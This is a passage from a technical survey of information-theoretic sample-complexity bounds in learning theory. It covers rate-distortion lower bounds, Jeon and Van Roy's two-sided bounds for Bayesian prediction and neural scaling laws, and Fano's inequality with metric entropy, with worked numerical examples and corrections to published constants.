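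The entropy h(W(S)) seldom has a closed form, so the paper suggests estimating it by simulation, once for each model. It also offers a quick substitute, an upper bound of −d_I(M − 1) ln(M − 1), but this bound is wrong for more than two classes. For example, a uniform prior over the probabilities of six outcomes has entropy −ln 120 ≈ −4.8, which is above the supposed maximum of −8.0. Even a correct upper bound would give only a rule of thumb, because overstating the entropy overstates the information a classifier needs.

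A second theorem applies to risk averaged over test inputs. It divides the input space into many disjoint interpolation sets, each made up of inputs with equal probability density, and replaces h(W(S)) with its average over those sets. If the sets cover only a fraction g of the input distribution, D/g replaces D.

The rate is also the amount of information that a machine that has learned a classifier must send for another machine to reconstruct it. *Information Bottleneck Methods for Distributed Learning* (Farajiparvar, Beirami and Nokleby, 2018) studies a related problem, in which one party compresses its training data for another to learn from. Here the training set is the source, and the receiver's prediction loss is the distortion.

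### From rate to sample size

The core inequality requires the samples to supply at least R(D). For smooth families, the Clarke–Barron formula gives the supply. Suppose the number of parameters t equals s(M − 1), as in logistic regression. Setting supply against demand for the L₁ risk then gives, for large n,

D ≥ 0.76 · (M − 1)/√n · exp(G/t), with G = h(W(S)) − h(θ) − ½ E[ln det J(θ)],

where 0.76 is √(π/2e). Solved for the sample size, the condition is n ≥ 0.58 · ((M − 1)/D)² · exp(2G/t).

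The difference h(W(S)) − h(θ) is the average logarithm of the factor by which the map from parameters to class probabilities scales volume. The Fisher information term measures how precisely samples determine the parameters. The bound is therefore high when the class probabilities are sensitive to parameters that take many samples to estimate precisely. Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many samples.

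If t is larger than s(M − 1), the bound falls faster than 1/√n, in proportion to n^(−t/(2s(M − 1))). For a model in which half the parameters describe only the inputs, the bound would be of order 1/n. That bound is valid but weak, because it counts information that is useless for classification. Counting only the information that the samples carry about W would remove the problem but make the calculation harder.

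### A loaded die

The simplest case study has no inputs. The learner sees n rolls of a die with M faces and estimates the probability of each face. The interpolation dimension is 1, and the single "input" has M − 1 free probabilities.

Suppose M = 6, the prior is uniform over all sets of face probabilities, and the target L₁ risk is 0.1, an average error of about 0.017 per face. The entropy of the prior is −ln 120 = −4.79 nats. The penalty term is −5 ln(2e · 0.1/5) = 11.09 nats, so the classifier needs at least 6.31 nats of information, or about 9.1 bits.

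The determinant of the Fisher information is 1/(θ₁θ₂⋯θ₆). (Nokleby and colleagues omit the last factor, which matters little when there are many faces.) Under the uniform prior, the average of −ln θᵢ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28, so half the expected log-determinant is 6.85. The supply is then

(5/2) ln(n/2πe) − 4.79 + 6.85 nats,

which reaches 6.31 at 94 rolls.

For large n the Bayes risk is about 1.54/√n, so the learner needs roughly 240 rolls, compared with the estimated 94. Part of the gap arises because the estimate ignores the sixth error, and counting all six errors, which must sum to zero, raises it to 164. Most of the remaining gap arises because rolls determine small probabilities more precisely than large ones, just as flips determine the bias of a strongly biased coin more precisely than that of a nearly fair one.

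The method gives a tighter bound in the worst case. Using a prior concentrated on nearly fair dice, Nokleby and colleagues derive a minimax lower bound of √(π(M − 1)/(2en)). The exact large-sample value, known from earlier work, is √(2(M − 1)/(πn)). These equal 0.760 and 0.798 times √((M − 1)/n). For six faces and the same target, the two formulas give 289 and 318 rolls.

All these figures drop the remainder in the Clarke–Barron formula, so they are estimates for finite n. A later method avoids the remainder by changing the measure of information. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) and *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) use Sibson's α-mutual information I_α, which approaches ordinary mutual information as α falls to 1. The bound, for any α > 1 and any ρ > 0, is

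Bayes risk ≥ ρ · (1 − [L(ρ) · exp(I_α)]^((α−1)/α)),

where L(ρ) is the largest prior probability that any fixed guess has loss below ρ. For the coin with a uniform prior, I_α has an exact formula at every n. The price is a weaker constant. For the mean absolute error in the coin's bias, the best α gives about 0.11/√n when n is large, against 0.28/√n from the rate-distortion argument and a true Bayes risk of 0.31/√n.

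### Documents and Gaussian classes

The multinomial classifier sorts documents by word counts. Each class has its own probabilities for the d words of a vocabulary, and every document has the same length. Nokleby and colleagues build an interpolation set from documents that each consist of one repeated word. Each document gives the ratio of its word's probabilities in the two classes, and d − 1 of them suffice, so d_I = d − 1.

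The resulting bound falls as 1/√n, but it applies to the worst test document, which may be one of these repetitive texts that no one would write. The paper leaves the average over realistic documents to future work. The published constant is also unreliable because, to get a closed form, the derivation sets each word's probability in one class to one minus its probability in the other. With more than two words, the resulting probabilities no longer sum to one.

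The Gaussian case is the classifier met earlier, with two classes centered at θ and −θ in d dimensions and noise variance σ². The class probabilities have the logistic form, and d orthogonal inputs of equal length make an interpolation set. Because the supply has an exact formula, the bound needs no large-sample approximation:

L₁ risk ≥ C · √(dσ²/(dσ² + n)).

The error bound barely changes until n is comparable to dσ², and then falls as 1/√n. The derivation of C contains algebra slips. It also treats test inputs as independent of θ, although in this model they cluster around θ and −θ.

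For test inputs that are independent of θ, with σ = 1 and large d, the sharper two-class count gives C of about 0.36. An L₁ risk of 0.1 then requires at least 12 examples per dimension, or 12,000 when d = 1,000. The original two-class count gives a lower bound of only about 2 per dimension. The Bayes risk in this setting is about 0.48 · √(d/(d + n)), so reaching a risk of 0.1 takes roughly 22 examples per dimension.

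A simple learner matches the 1/√n rate in these smooth problems. It estimates θ by maximum likelihood and substitutes the estimate into p(y|x,θ). If the class probabilities change at a bounded rate with θ, their error shrinks as fast as the error in θ.

The last case study is the noiseless threshold on a line, where the information provided by the training samples grows faster, so the error bound falls as 1/n.

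| Problem | Interpolation dimension | Lower bound on L₁ risk | Comparison with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over M outcomes, worst case | 1 | 0.76 · √((M − 1)/n) | 5% too low for large n |
| Multinomial classifier, d words | d − 1 | order 1/√n | rate matches |
| Gaussian classifier, d dimensions | d | C · √(dσ²/(dσ² + n)) | rate matches; about 25% too low in the case above |
| Noiseless threshold | not needed | about 0.56/n | true risk is 1/(n + 2) |

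### When the labels are noiseless

Nokleby and Beirami extended the threshold result to *realizable* models, in which θ and the input together determine the label. The loss is then the probability that the learned classifier and the true one disagree on a new input. The proof can't use interpolation sets, because every class probability is 0 or 1 and has no differential entropy. It works with the parameters directly, which requires that changing the parameters changes the predictions.

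Their condition is a Lipschitz condition in reverse. An ordinary Lipschitz condition says that a function changes at most in proportion to its argument, and this one says that it changes at least in proportion. For some constant μ > 0, and any random way of perturbing θ into θ′, the average probability of disagreement must be at least μ times the average of the largest coordinate of |θ − θ′|. For the threshold, μ = 1. With t parameters, the condition gives

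R(D) ≥ h(θ) − t ln(2eD/μ).

The condition fails when different parameters define the same classifier. A hyperplane through the origin depends only on the direction of θ, so doubling θ doesn't change the classifier. Nokleby and Beirami restore the condition by fixing the length of θ, which leaves d − 1 free parameters and gives μ = 1/π. The condition is harder to restore for neural networks. Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, point out that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. They suggest fixing a standard order, but expect the other conditions to be difficult to meet at the same time.

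Combining this demand with the VC cap on the information supplied gives

error ≥ (μ/2e) · exp(h(θ)/t) · (d_vc/(en))^(d_vc/t), for n ≥ d_vc.

When the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, the bound is of order d_vc/n, which matches the known upper bounds up to a logarithmic factor, provided that μ and the prior entropy per parameter don't shrink as the dimension grows. The constants can still differ greatly. For a threshold and 1,000 random samples, the lower bound is 0.00007, the exact Bayes risk is 0.0005, and the upper bound that Nokleby and Beirami cite is 0.027. Using the exact supply instead of the VC cap raises the lower bound to 0.00028.

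Their theorem covers only *plug-in* learners, which choose one value of θ and classify with it. An optimal Bayesian classifier may combine the predictions of many values. They conjecture that the two kinds of learner have errors of the same order under mild conditions. This is true for noiseless labels, because a learner can replace any classifier with the member of the family that disagrees with it least. By the triangle inequality, the replacement disagrees with the truth at most twice as often as the original, so half the plug-in bound holds for every learner.

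For hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, the VC cap makes the bound fall as n^(−d/(d−1)), faster than the true error. Winder published a result in 1966, quoted by Hsu and Mazumdar (2023) in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, that such hyperplanes can label n points in at most 2(en/(d − 1))^(d−1) ways. The supply is at most the logarithm of this number. This smaller cap grows as (d − 1) ln n, as Nokleby and Beirami conjectured, and restores the 1/n rate. The coefficient d − 1 can't be smaller, because known learners reach an error of order 1/n up to a logarithmic factor, and the core inequality requires the samples to supply enough information for that.

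### Between noisy and noiseless labels

The lower and upper bounds match less closely when label noise also affects the test data. Suppose the probabilities of the two labels differ by at least τ at every input. Randomly flipping 45% of the labels, for example, gives τ = 0.1. Nokleby and Beirami's lower bound is proportional to τ/n, while the known upper bound is proportional to 1/(τn), apart from a logarithm. Ignoring the logarithm, these rates differ by a factor of 100 at τ = 0.1.

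They explain the gap partly by arguing that heavy noise makes the excess error easier to keep small, since even the best classifier is often wrong. They reject a lower supply of information as the cause, but for a threshold, the constant loss of information from noise accounts for the gap. With heavy noise, the learner can locate the boundary only to within about 1/(τ²n), compared with 1/n for clean labels, so the samples supply about 2 ln(1/τ) fewer nats. Including this loss multiplies the lower bound by 1/τ², which brings it to the order of 1/(τn).

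In logistic regression the noise is concentrated near the boundary, and the change from the 1/√n rate to the 1/n rate happens in stages. Hsu and Mazumdar study Gaussian inputs and a parameter θ of length 1, with class probability 1/(1 + exp(−βxᵀθ)). A larger β means less noise. For an error ε in θ, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample complexity is

- d/(β²ε²) for β up to about 1,
- d/(βε²) for β between about 1 and 1/ε,
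- d/ε for larger β.

With ε = 0.01, this is on the order of 10,000 samples per dimension at β = 1, 1,000 at β = 10, and 100 once β reaches 100. In the middle range, only a fraction of about 1/β of the inputs fall close enough to the boundary for their labels to be uncertain, and those inputs supply most of the information about θ. Once the uncertain zone is narrower than the target error, the labels are effectively noiseless. Hsu and Mazumdar could not get the best lower bound in that last range from an entropy argument, so they adapted a proof by Long that counts labelings.

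## Optimal Bayesian prediction, bounded from both sides

The rate-distortion bounds so far are only lower bounds. Measuring how loose they are required a separate calculation of the Bayes risk, which is infeasible for a neural network. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, avoid this calculation by changing the loss. Their learner predicts probabilities, and they score it with the logarithmic loss, for which the rate-distortion function bounds the sample complexity from both above and below.

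### Prediction error as information

The unknown θ is now an *environment*, a rule that gives the distribution of the output for each input. The learner knows the prior on θ. Inputs are independent random draws that carry no information about θ. At each step, the learner sees all earlier input-output pairs and a new input, then gives a probability distribution P for the new output. Its loss is −ln of the probability, or density, that P assigns to the actual output.

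A forecaster who knew θ would announce the true distribution P*. Announcing P instead increases the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P*‖P). For a classifier, minimizing cross-entropy, the usual training loss of neural networks, also minimizes this divergence. If the output and the forecast are both Gaussian with the same known variance σ², the divergence is the squared error of the forecast mean divided by 2σ².

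The *regret* Reg(n) is the extra loss of the best possible learner, added up over n predictions and averaged over the prior and the data. Haussler and Barron's comparison of a Bayesian with an omniscient scientist already relied on the fact that this regret is a mutual information. The derivation is short:

1. The best forecast is P̂, the average of P* over the posterior. Any other forecast P costs D(P̂‖P) more on average.
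2. The expected extra loss of P̂ is the average divergence between the output's distribution given θ and its distribution given only the data and the new input. This average is, by definition, the mutual information between θ and the new output, given what the learner has already seen.
3. By the chain rule, the information from successive outputs adds up to the information in the whole training set. The inputs add nothing.

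Hence

Reg(n) = I(θ; Zⁿ).

If θ can take only finitely many values, the regret cannot exceed the entropy of θ. With 1,000 equally likely environments, the regret is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however many predictions the learner makes. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, find the same identity in earlier work on data compression, sequential prediction and density estimation.

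Jeon and colleagues define the sample complexity T_ε as the smallest n for which Reg(n)/n ≤ ε. Reg(n)/n is the error averaged over time, so it includes the poor early predictions. By the identity, T_ε is also the sample size at which the average information per sample has fallen to ε.

### Proof of the two bounds

A continuous θ has infinite entropy, so the entropy bound is useless for it. Jeon and colleagues therefore consider a *proxy* θ̃, which is any random quantity that depends on θ and is independent of the data once θ is known. A rounded copy of the parameters is one example. The distortion of a proxy is the expected extra loss of the best forecast that uses the proxy and the input alone. The rate-distortion function of the environment is then

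H_ε = min I(θ; θ̃), over all proxies with distortion at most ε.

Because the distortion is itself a prediction error, parameter errors do not have to be converted into prediction errors, a step for which Nokleby and Beirami needed a reverse Lipschitz condition. A proxy also does not have to distinguish networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

The main theorem is

H_ε/ε ≤ T_ε ≤ 2H_{ε/2}/ε, with the right-hand side rounded up.

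For the lower bound, let n = T_ε, so that the average error over n predictions is at most ε. The expected error never rises as data accumulate, so the last error is no larger than the average, and hence at most ε. The learner made that last prediction from n − 1 samples, so an independent set of n − 1 samples from the same environment is a proxy with distortion at most ε and must carry at least H_ε nats about θ. The full training set carries at least as much, so Reg(n) ≥ H_ε. Since Reg(n) ≤ εn by the choice of n, it follows that H_ε ≤ εT_ε.

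For the upper bound, take any proxy with distortion at most ε/2. Handing the proxy to the learner can only add information, so I(θ; Zⁿ) is at most I(θ; θ̃) plus the information that the data add once θ̃ is known. A learner that knew the proxy and ignored the data would lose at most ε/2 per prediction, so the second part is at most εn/2. Choosing the proxy that carries the least information gives

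Reg(n) ≤ H_{ε/2} + εn/2,

and the right-hand side is at most εn as soon as n ≥ 2H_{ε/2}/ε.

The proxy appears only in the proof. The ordinary Bayesian learner meets the bound without access to it.

Shannon's achievability proof needed an encoder that picks the codeword, and random sampling has no such encoder. Logarithmic loss makes up for this because a random sample supplies little information only when the learner already predicts its output well. A learner whose error is above ε gains more than ε nats from each sample, so its error cannot stay above ε for long.

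The two bounds differ by a factor of 2 and in whether they use ε or ε/2. When H_ε grows as ln(1/ε), the ratio of the bounds approaches 2 for small ε. If H_ε grew as 1/ε, the ratio would be 4.

### The Gaussian mean again

Take the earlier Gaussian mean, again with prior and noise variance 1, and a target of ε = 0.01 nats. Jeon and colleagues show that for this problem

H_ε = ½ ln(1/(e^{2ε} − 1)),

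which is 1.951 nats at the target. The lower bound is then 195.1, so at least 196 samples. The exact regret is ½ ln(1 + n), and its average over n predictions first falls to 0.01 at n = 283. For the upper bound, H_{0.005} is 2.300 nats, which gives 461 samples.

The proof of the upper bound splits the allowed error ε evenly between the proxy's distortion and the error from learning the proxy. Any other split is also valid, so T_ε is at most H_{ε−δ}/δ, rounded up, for every δ between 0 and ε. The best choice here, δ ≈ 0.0085, lowers the upper bound from 461 to 342.

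Averaging the error over time affects the number of samples required more than either gap does. After n samples, the expected error of the next prediction is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)), which falls below 0.01 after 49 samples. Including the early predictions in an average raises the requirement almost sixfold, to 283. At ε = 0.0001 the factor is about 11. It keeps growing as ε shrinks because, in a smooth family with t parameters, the latest error is about t/(2n), while the average error is about (t/(2n)) ln n.

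Jeon and Van Roy (2022) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning*, the shorter conference version of the work, that T_ε is an upper bound on the number of samples needed for a small error on the next prediction. Upper bounds on T_ε are therefore also upper bounds on sample complexity in the usual sense. Lower bounds do not carry over, since 196 is four times the 49 samples that are enough. For the error after training, the valid lower bound is the core inequality, which requires I(θ; Zⁿ) ≥ H_ε and here gives 49, the exact answer.

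### Linear regression and deep networks

In the linear-regression problem, the output is θᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where θ has d independent components of variance 1 and the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. For Gaussian weights and small ε, Jeon and colleagues bound T_ε above and below by multiples of (d/ε) ln(1/ε). With d = 100, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.001, the lower bound is about 241,000 samples and the upper bound is about 1.15 million. The true value, calculated from the exact regret, is about 670,000.

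The lower bound is stated for a wider class of weights, but it cannot hold for all of them. The class includes weights that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their entropy is d ln 2, so H_ε cannot exceed that, but the stated bound grows without limit as ε shrinks. The proof uses the rate-distortion function of a Gaussian source, and other sources can have a lower one.

The deep networks have K layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The input has d dimensions, and the output is a single number with Gaussian noise. Jeon and colleagues study two priors on the weights. In the first, each hidden layer has N units and all weights are independent, with variances that keep the signal at about the same size from layer to layer. The upper bound on T_ε is then roughly proportional to KN² + dN, which is about the number of weights.

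Such proofs are difficult for deep networks because later layers can magnify an error made in an early one. A large N × N matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/N can double the length of some inputs. In a worst-case analysis, squared errors can therefore grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, over ten layers. On average, though, such a matrix leaves the squared length unchanged. Jeon and colleagues use the chain rule to split the total error into one term per layer, then show that later layers don't magnify any of these terms when averaged over the prior. The rate-distortion function of a K-layer network at distortion ε is then at most the sum of K single-layer functions, each at distortion ε/K.

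Earlier bounds based on the VC dimension grow roughly as K²N², a factor of K faster than the newer bounds. Part of the improvement comes from a weaker guarantee, since the newer bounds hold on average under one prior, while the earlier ones hold for any data distribution.

The second prior makes the weights within a layer depend on one another. Each layer feeds its inputs to N hidden units and then mixes their outputs. For each mixture, the absolute values of the N weights sum to a fixed total, and their shares of that total follow a *Dirichlet distribution* with scale parameter M. When M is much smaller than N, a few weights make up most of the total. The resulting upper bound is linear in K and M and quadratic in d, up to logarithms. It does not depend on N, so the layers can be arbitrarily wide.

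| Problem | Lower bound on T_ε | Upper bound on T_ε |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, unit variances | (1/2ε) ln(1/(e^{2ε} − 1)) | (1/ε) ln(1/(e^ε − 1)) |
| Linear regression, Gaussian weights | (d/2ε) ln(d/(2(4d + σ²)ε)) | (d/ε) ln(d/(σ²ε)) |
| Deep ReLU network, independent weights | none | ((KN² + dN)/ε) ln(K/(σ²ε)) |
| Deep ReLU network, Dirichlet weights | none | (2d²MK/ε) ln²(6K/(σ²ε)) |

In the last entry, the published theorem omits the square on the logarithm, although the bound on H_ε from which it follows has one.

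Two cells are empty because the general theorem gives a lower bound when H_ε can be bounded from below, but Jeon and colleagues bound H_ε for the networks only from above, by exhibiting proxies that predict well. A lower bound would require showing that no shorter description predicts as well, which their analysis does not do. The conference version has the same limitation. Its own wide-network model, which mixes fixed functions with Dirichlet weights, has an upper bound that grows as K²/ε² and depends only logarithmically on width.

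### Gradient descent on random networks

All these results concern a learner that computes exact posterior averages, which is infeasible for a network of any size. To test whether ordinary training performs nearly as well, Jeon and colleagues trained "student" networks on data generated by random "teacher" networks with one hidden layer.

For independent Gaussian weights, the input dimension d and the width N each ranged over the powers of two from 1 to 128. For Dirichlet weights, d and M ranged from 1 to 32, and N was four times the larger of the two. The noise had standard deviation 0.1 or 0.2, and the target errors ran from 1 down to 0.01 nats (0.1 for the largest Gaussian teachers). Each configuration had at least 32 trials. The students also had one hidden layer, and an automatic search chose its width by the error on a held-out fifth of the data. Training used the Adam variant of stochastic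 gradient descent, with early stopping as the only explicit regularization. The sample size doubled until the average test error met the target, so each measured sample complexity is accurate to within a factor of two.

| Teacher | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | 1.79 dN/ε | 1.11 dN/ε |
| Dirichlet weights | 3.92 dM/ε | 2.18 dM/ε |

The table gives the fitted number of samples. More noise lowers this number because ε is the squared error divided by 2σ², so a fixed ε allows a larger squared error. For Dirichlet teachers, the test error also stopped depending on N once N was large, as the theory predicts.

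With d = N = 64, noise 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the fitted line gives about 73,000 samples, compared with a theoretical upper bound of about 460,000. This comparison makes gradient descent look somewhat better than it should, because the experiments measured the error after training, while the theorem bounds the time-averaged error.

Jeon and colleagues observed that the sample complexity of gradient descent scales like an upper bound on that of an optimal learner. They conclude that gradient descent nearly achieves the optimal sample complexity, but an optimal learner could need far fewer samples than the bound. The large-sample error of t/(2n) gives a rough estimate of the difference. With t ≈ dN parameters, an optimal learner would need about 0.5 dN/ε samples. If that formula already holds at these sizes, gradient descent needs two to four times as many, and some of this excess comes from rounding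 sample sizes up to powers of two. The measured sample complexity also grew noticeably faster than 1/ε at the smallest errors, where the large-sample formula should be most accurate.

Tuning the student's width also reduced test error. When the noise was 0.1, students with the teacher's width had test errors 2.8 times as high as students with a tuned width, averaged geometrically. The median ratio was only 1.5, so a minority of bad runs accounts for much of the difference.

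### Other losses and the latest prediction

Xu and Raginsky study the error of the next prediction directly, including for losses other than the logarithmic one. Their *minimum excess risk* is the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss attainable from n samples, minus the lowest expected loss attainable if θ were known. For the logarithmic loss, it equals the information that one more output would give about θ. Because each new output gives no more information about θ than the one before, the minimum excess risk is at most I(θ; Zⁿ)/n for this loss, and in smooth families with t parameters it shrinks as t/(2n).

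Xu and Raginsky prove that this quantity, denoted J, also bounds the minimum excess risk under other losses. If outputs are at most b in absolute value, the minimum excess risk under squared error is at most 2b²J. Under the zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, it is at most √(J/2). With J = 0.01 nats, the excess squared error is at most 0.02b² and the excess error rate is at most 7.1 percentage points. Because of the square root, the zero-one bound decays only as 1/√n in smooth families, but for noiseless binary labels Xu and Raginsky recover a rate of order d_vc/n.

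These are all upper bounds, and they have no general converse in terms of J. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give an example in which the output has two parts. The first equals one parameter exactly, the second is another parameter plus noise, and the loss ignores the second part. A single sample removes all excess risk, but further samples still add information about the second parameter, so a lower bound has to count only the information relevant to the loss.

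They therefore return to rate-distortion theory and bound the minimum excess risk from both sides with two optimization problems. The lower bound allows any encoder that observes θ and sends I(θ; Zⁿ) nats, which is the core inequality with excess loss as the distortion. The upper bound requires the learner to work from the training set and extract at most I(θ; Zⁿ) nats from it. This restriction can increase the learner's risk. For a Gaussian mean, the best estimate is an exact function of real-valued data, so it carries infinite information about the training set, although only ½ ln(1 + n) nats of that concern θ. For bounded losses, the restricted learner still has a square-root guarantee like Xu and Raginsky's.

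Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues combine the lower problem with the Shannon lower bound and the Clarke–Barron formula to prove a lower bound of order p/n for models with p parameters. In linear regression with squared error and noise variance σ², the bound is pσ²/n, which ordinary least squares attains in the limit of large n. The theorem requires a smooth family with finitely many parameters and a convex set of optimal predictors, and the paper leaves open the case of infinitely many parameters.

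### Network size and scaling laws

Infinite-width networks are where Jeon and Van Roy took the framework next. A real learner can fit only a finite model, so its error has two sources: too little data to learn the model, and a model too small to match the environment. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, bound the time-averaged error by one term for each:

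error ≤ I(θ; θ̃)/n + distortion of θ̃,

where θ̃ is now the best small model the learner can represent. The proof resembles the upper half of the two-sided theorem, but here the proxy also limits what the learner can predict.

The environment is a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and Dirichlet-type weights of scale M. The small model averages the signed outputs of m hidden units, each drawn at random with probability equal to the absolute value of its weight. Units with large weights are drawn repeatedly, so the number of distinct units grows only as M ln(1 + m/M), and describing them takes correspondingly little information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) contains an earlier version of this argument, in which the approximation error is at most (M + 1)/m nats regardless of the original width.

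If training compute is proportional to parameters times samples, a fixed computing budget C forces a trade-off between model size and data. Jeon and Van Roy prove that their bound is minimized when the parameter count and the sample count are each about √C, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, M = 100 and C = 10¹², the bound is lowest at about 190,000 parameters and 5.2 million samples. Multiplying C by 100 raises the best parameter count about eightfold and the best sample count about twelvefold; without the logarithmic factors, both would rise tenfold.

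Linear growth of data with model size agrees with the experiments on large language models that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the theorem minimizes an upper bound on the error, and Jeon and Van Roy only conjecture that the bound is tight up to logarithms. If the true error fell differently with model size, the best division of the budget between data and model size would change.

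### Where the prior comes from

Every result in this framework is an average over a prior, and the priors for networks seem chosen to make the proofs work. The upper bound grows with width when the weights are independent, but not when they have a Dirichlet prior, because that prior concentrates the weight on few units. A sceptic could object that the Dirichlet result assumes the simplicity it is supposed to explain, since nothing shows that images or text come from such networks.

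*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) extends the framework to sequences generated by transformers and to learning across related tasks. Jeon and Van Roy also reply to the general complaint about subjective priors. They cite Savage's theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they held subjective probabilities. They also argue that a theory of learning should be judged by how well it describes and predicts what happens with real data, and they say that bounds that hold for every distribution do badly by that standard. For example, if the label depends on only the first of d inputs in one problem and on all d in another, the first problem should take fewer samples to learn. But an analysis based on VC dimension gives the same bound for both problems if the learner uses the same family of classifiers.

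The example is a good argument for using some prior, but neither it nor Savage's theorem supports a particular one. The experiments can't show which prior to use either, because Jeon and colleagues drew the teacher networks from the same priors that the theorems assume. They tested whether gradient descent can substitute for Bayesian inference when the prior is correct.

The extra error from a wrong prior depends on how the prior is wrong. In linear regression, Jeon and colleagues consider an agent whose prior has mean μ instead of the correct mean 0. The extra error shrinks as 1/n², faster than the error that remains under the correct prior. More generally, if the true prior is P and the agent uses Q, the total extra loss over all predictions is at most D(P‖Q), by the data processing inequality. For a shift of length 1 in the mean, this bound is half a nat.

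An agent that leaves out a relevant feature, and so treats its weight as certainly zero, never recovers. Here D(P‖Q) is infinite, and the agent goes on losing 1/(2σ²) nats per prediction on average. (The published formula gives a smaller loss, which would be correct for an agent that widened its forecasts to allow for the missing feature.)

An unrealistic prior does limited harm to a lower bound, because a lower bound on the Bayes risk under any prior also holds for the minimax risk. This is not true of upper bounds, which are the only bounds the framework has so far produced for deep networks.

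## Worst-case bounds: Fano's inequality, metric entropy and VC dimension

A worst-case bound is stated without a prior, but its proof usually uses one. Any prior gives a valid bound, so the aim is to choose one that makes learning hard. A common choice is a uniform prior over a finite set of hypotheses that differ a lot in loss but produce similar data.

### Fano's inequality

Let θ be one of M equally likely hypotheses, and let the distortion be 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. The average distortion D is then the probability of error. Someone who knows the guess may still be unsure whether it is wrong, which accounts for at most H(D) nats. If it is wrong, the truth is one of M − 1 others, which adds at most ln(M − 1) nats. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives

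R(D) = ln M − H(D) − D ln(M − 1), for D up to 1 − 1/M.

Equality holds when errors fall evenly on the other hypotheses. By the core inequality, the samples must supply at least this much information. Since H(D) is at most ln 2 and ln(M − 1) is less than ln M,

error probability ≥ 1 − (I(θ; Zⁿ) + ln 2)/ln M.

This is the usual form of Fano's inequality. With 1,000 hypotheses and an allowed error probability of 10%, the exact formula gives a lower bound of 5.89 nats and the simplified one gives 5.52.

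The simplification weakens the bound more when M is small, and for two hypotheses the right-hand side is never positive. Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014), in *On Bayes risk lower bounds*, replace ln 2 with ln(1 + R₀), where R₀ is the error probability of the best guess made without data. For two equally likely hypotheses, their bound is positive whenever the samples supply less than 0.29 nats of information. The exact formula is positive up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

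In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) call the inequality the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving lower bounds and arguably still the most versatile. Their examples include group testing, sparse regression and convex optimization.

### From guessing to estimating

Fano's inequality bounds the probability of error when guessing from a finite list, so applying it to a continuous parameter takes a few more steps. An example is estimating a Gaussian mean in d dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate and total squared error as the loss.

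1. **Packing.** In a ball of radius r, choose as many points as possible with every pair more than r/2 apart. Balls of radius r/2 around these points cover the whole ball, since otherwise another point would fit. Each has 2⁻ᵈ of the volume, so there are at least 2ᵈ points.
2. **Separation.** Let the learner guess the chosen point nearest to its estimate. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is at least r/4 from the truth, so the squared error is at least r²/16.
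3. **Divergence.** The mutual information is at most the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the M data distributions to any one reference distribution. With the ball's centre as the reference mean, that divergence is at most nr²/2.
4. **Fano.** Set r² = (d − 2) ln 2/n. The information plus ln 2 is then at most half of d ln 2, so the learner guesses wrong at least half the time.

The worst-case error is therefore at least r²/32, or about 0.022(d − 2)/n. The true minimax risk is d/n, so the bound has the right order, but its constant is about 46 times too small when d is large.

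Part of the loss comes from replacing a continuous parameter with isolated points. Duchi and Wainwright avoid this in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) by comparing volumes. With a uniform prior on the same ball, any guess made without data has probability at most 2⁻ᵈ of being within r/2 of the truth. This raises the bound fourfold, to about 0.087(d − 2)/n.

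A wide Gaussian prior and the exact rate-distortion function gave d/n with no loss, but that calculation requires a tractable R(D). Fano's method can be applied with only a count of hypotheses and an upper bound on a divergence.

### Metric entropy

The divergence step works because the ball's radius is only about √(d/n). For large classes of functions, statisticians used to look for a suitable cluster of hypotheses separately in each problem. *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence* (Yang and Barron, 1999) showed that for many such classes a count over the whole class is enough.

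Their learner estimates an unknown probability density from n independent samples. Let N(r) be the smallest number of reference densities such that every density in the class has divergence at most r² from one of them. Let M(s) be the largest number of densities in the class with every pair more than s apart. Then log N(r) is the *covering entropy* and log M(s) is the *packing entropy*, and both are called *metric entropy*.

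Yang and Barron bound the information supplied by

I(θ; Zⁿ) ≤ ln N(r) + nr².

The proof uses an equal mixture of the reference distributions as the single reference in the divergence step. The mixture gives any dataset at least 1/N(r) times the probability that the nearest reference density gives it. For n samples, the divergence from that nearest density is at most nr², so the divergence from the mixture is at most nr² + ln N(r).

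The radius rₙ is chosen so that the two terms are equal, which makes the mutual information at most 2nrₙ². If s is then chosen so that ln M(s) = 4nrₙ² + 2 ln 2, Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least one half. The minimax squared distance is therefore at least s²/8 if the distance obeys the triangle inequality.

The same covering gives an upper bound. A Bayesian who puts equal prior weight on the reference densities has total regret of at most 2nrₙ², whatever the true density is. Averaging the n successive forecasts gives an estimate whose expected divergence is at most 2rₙ².

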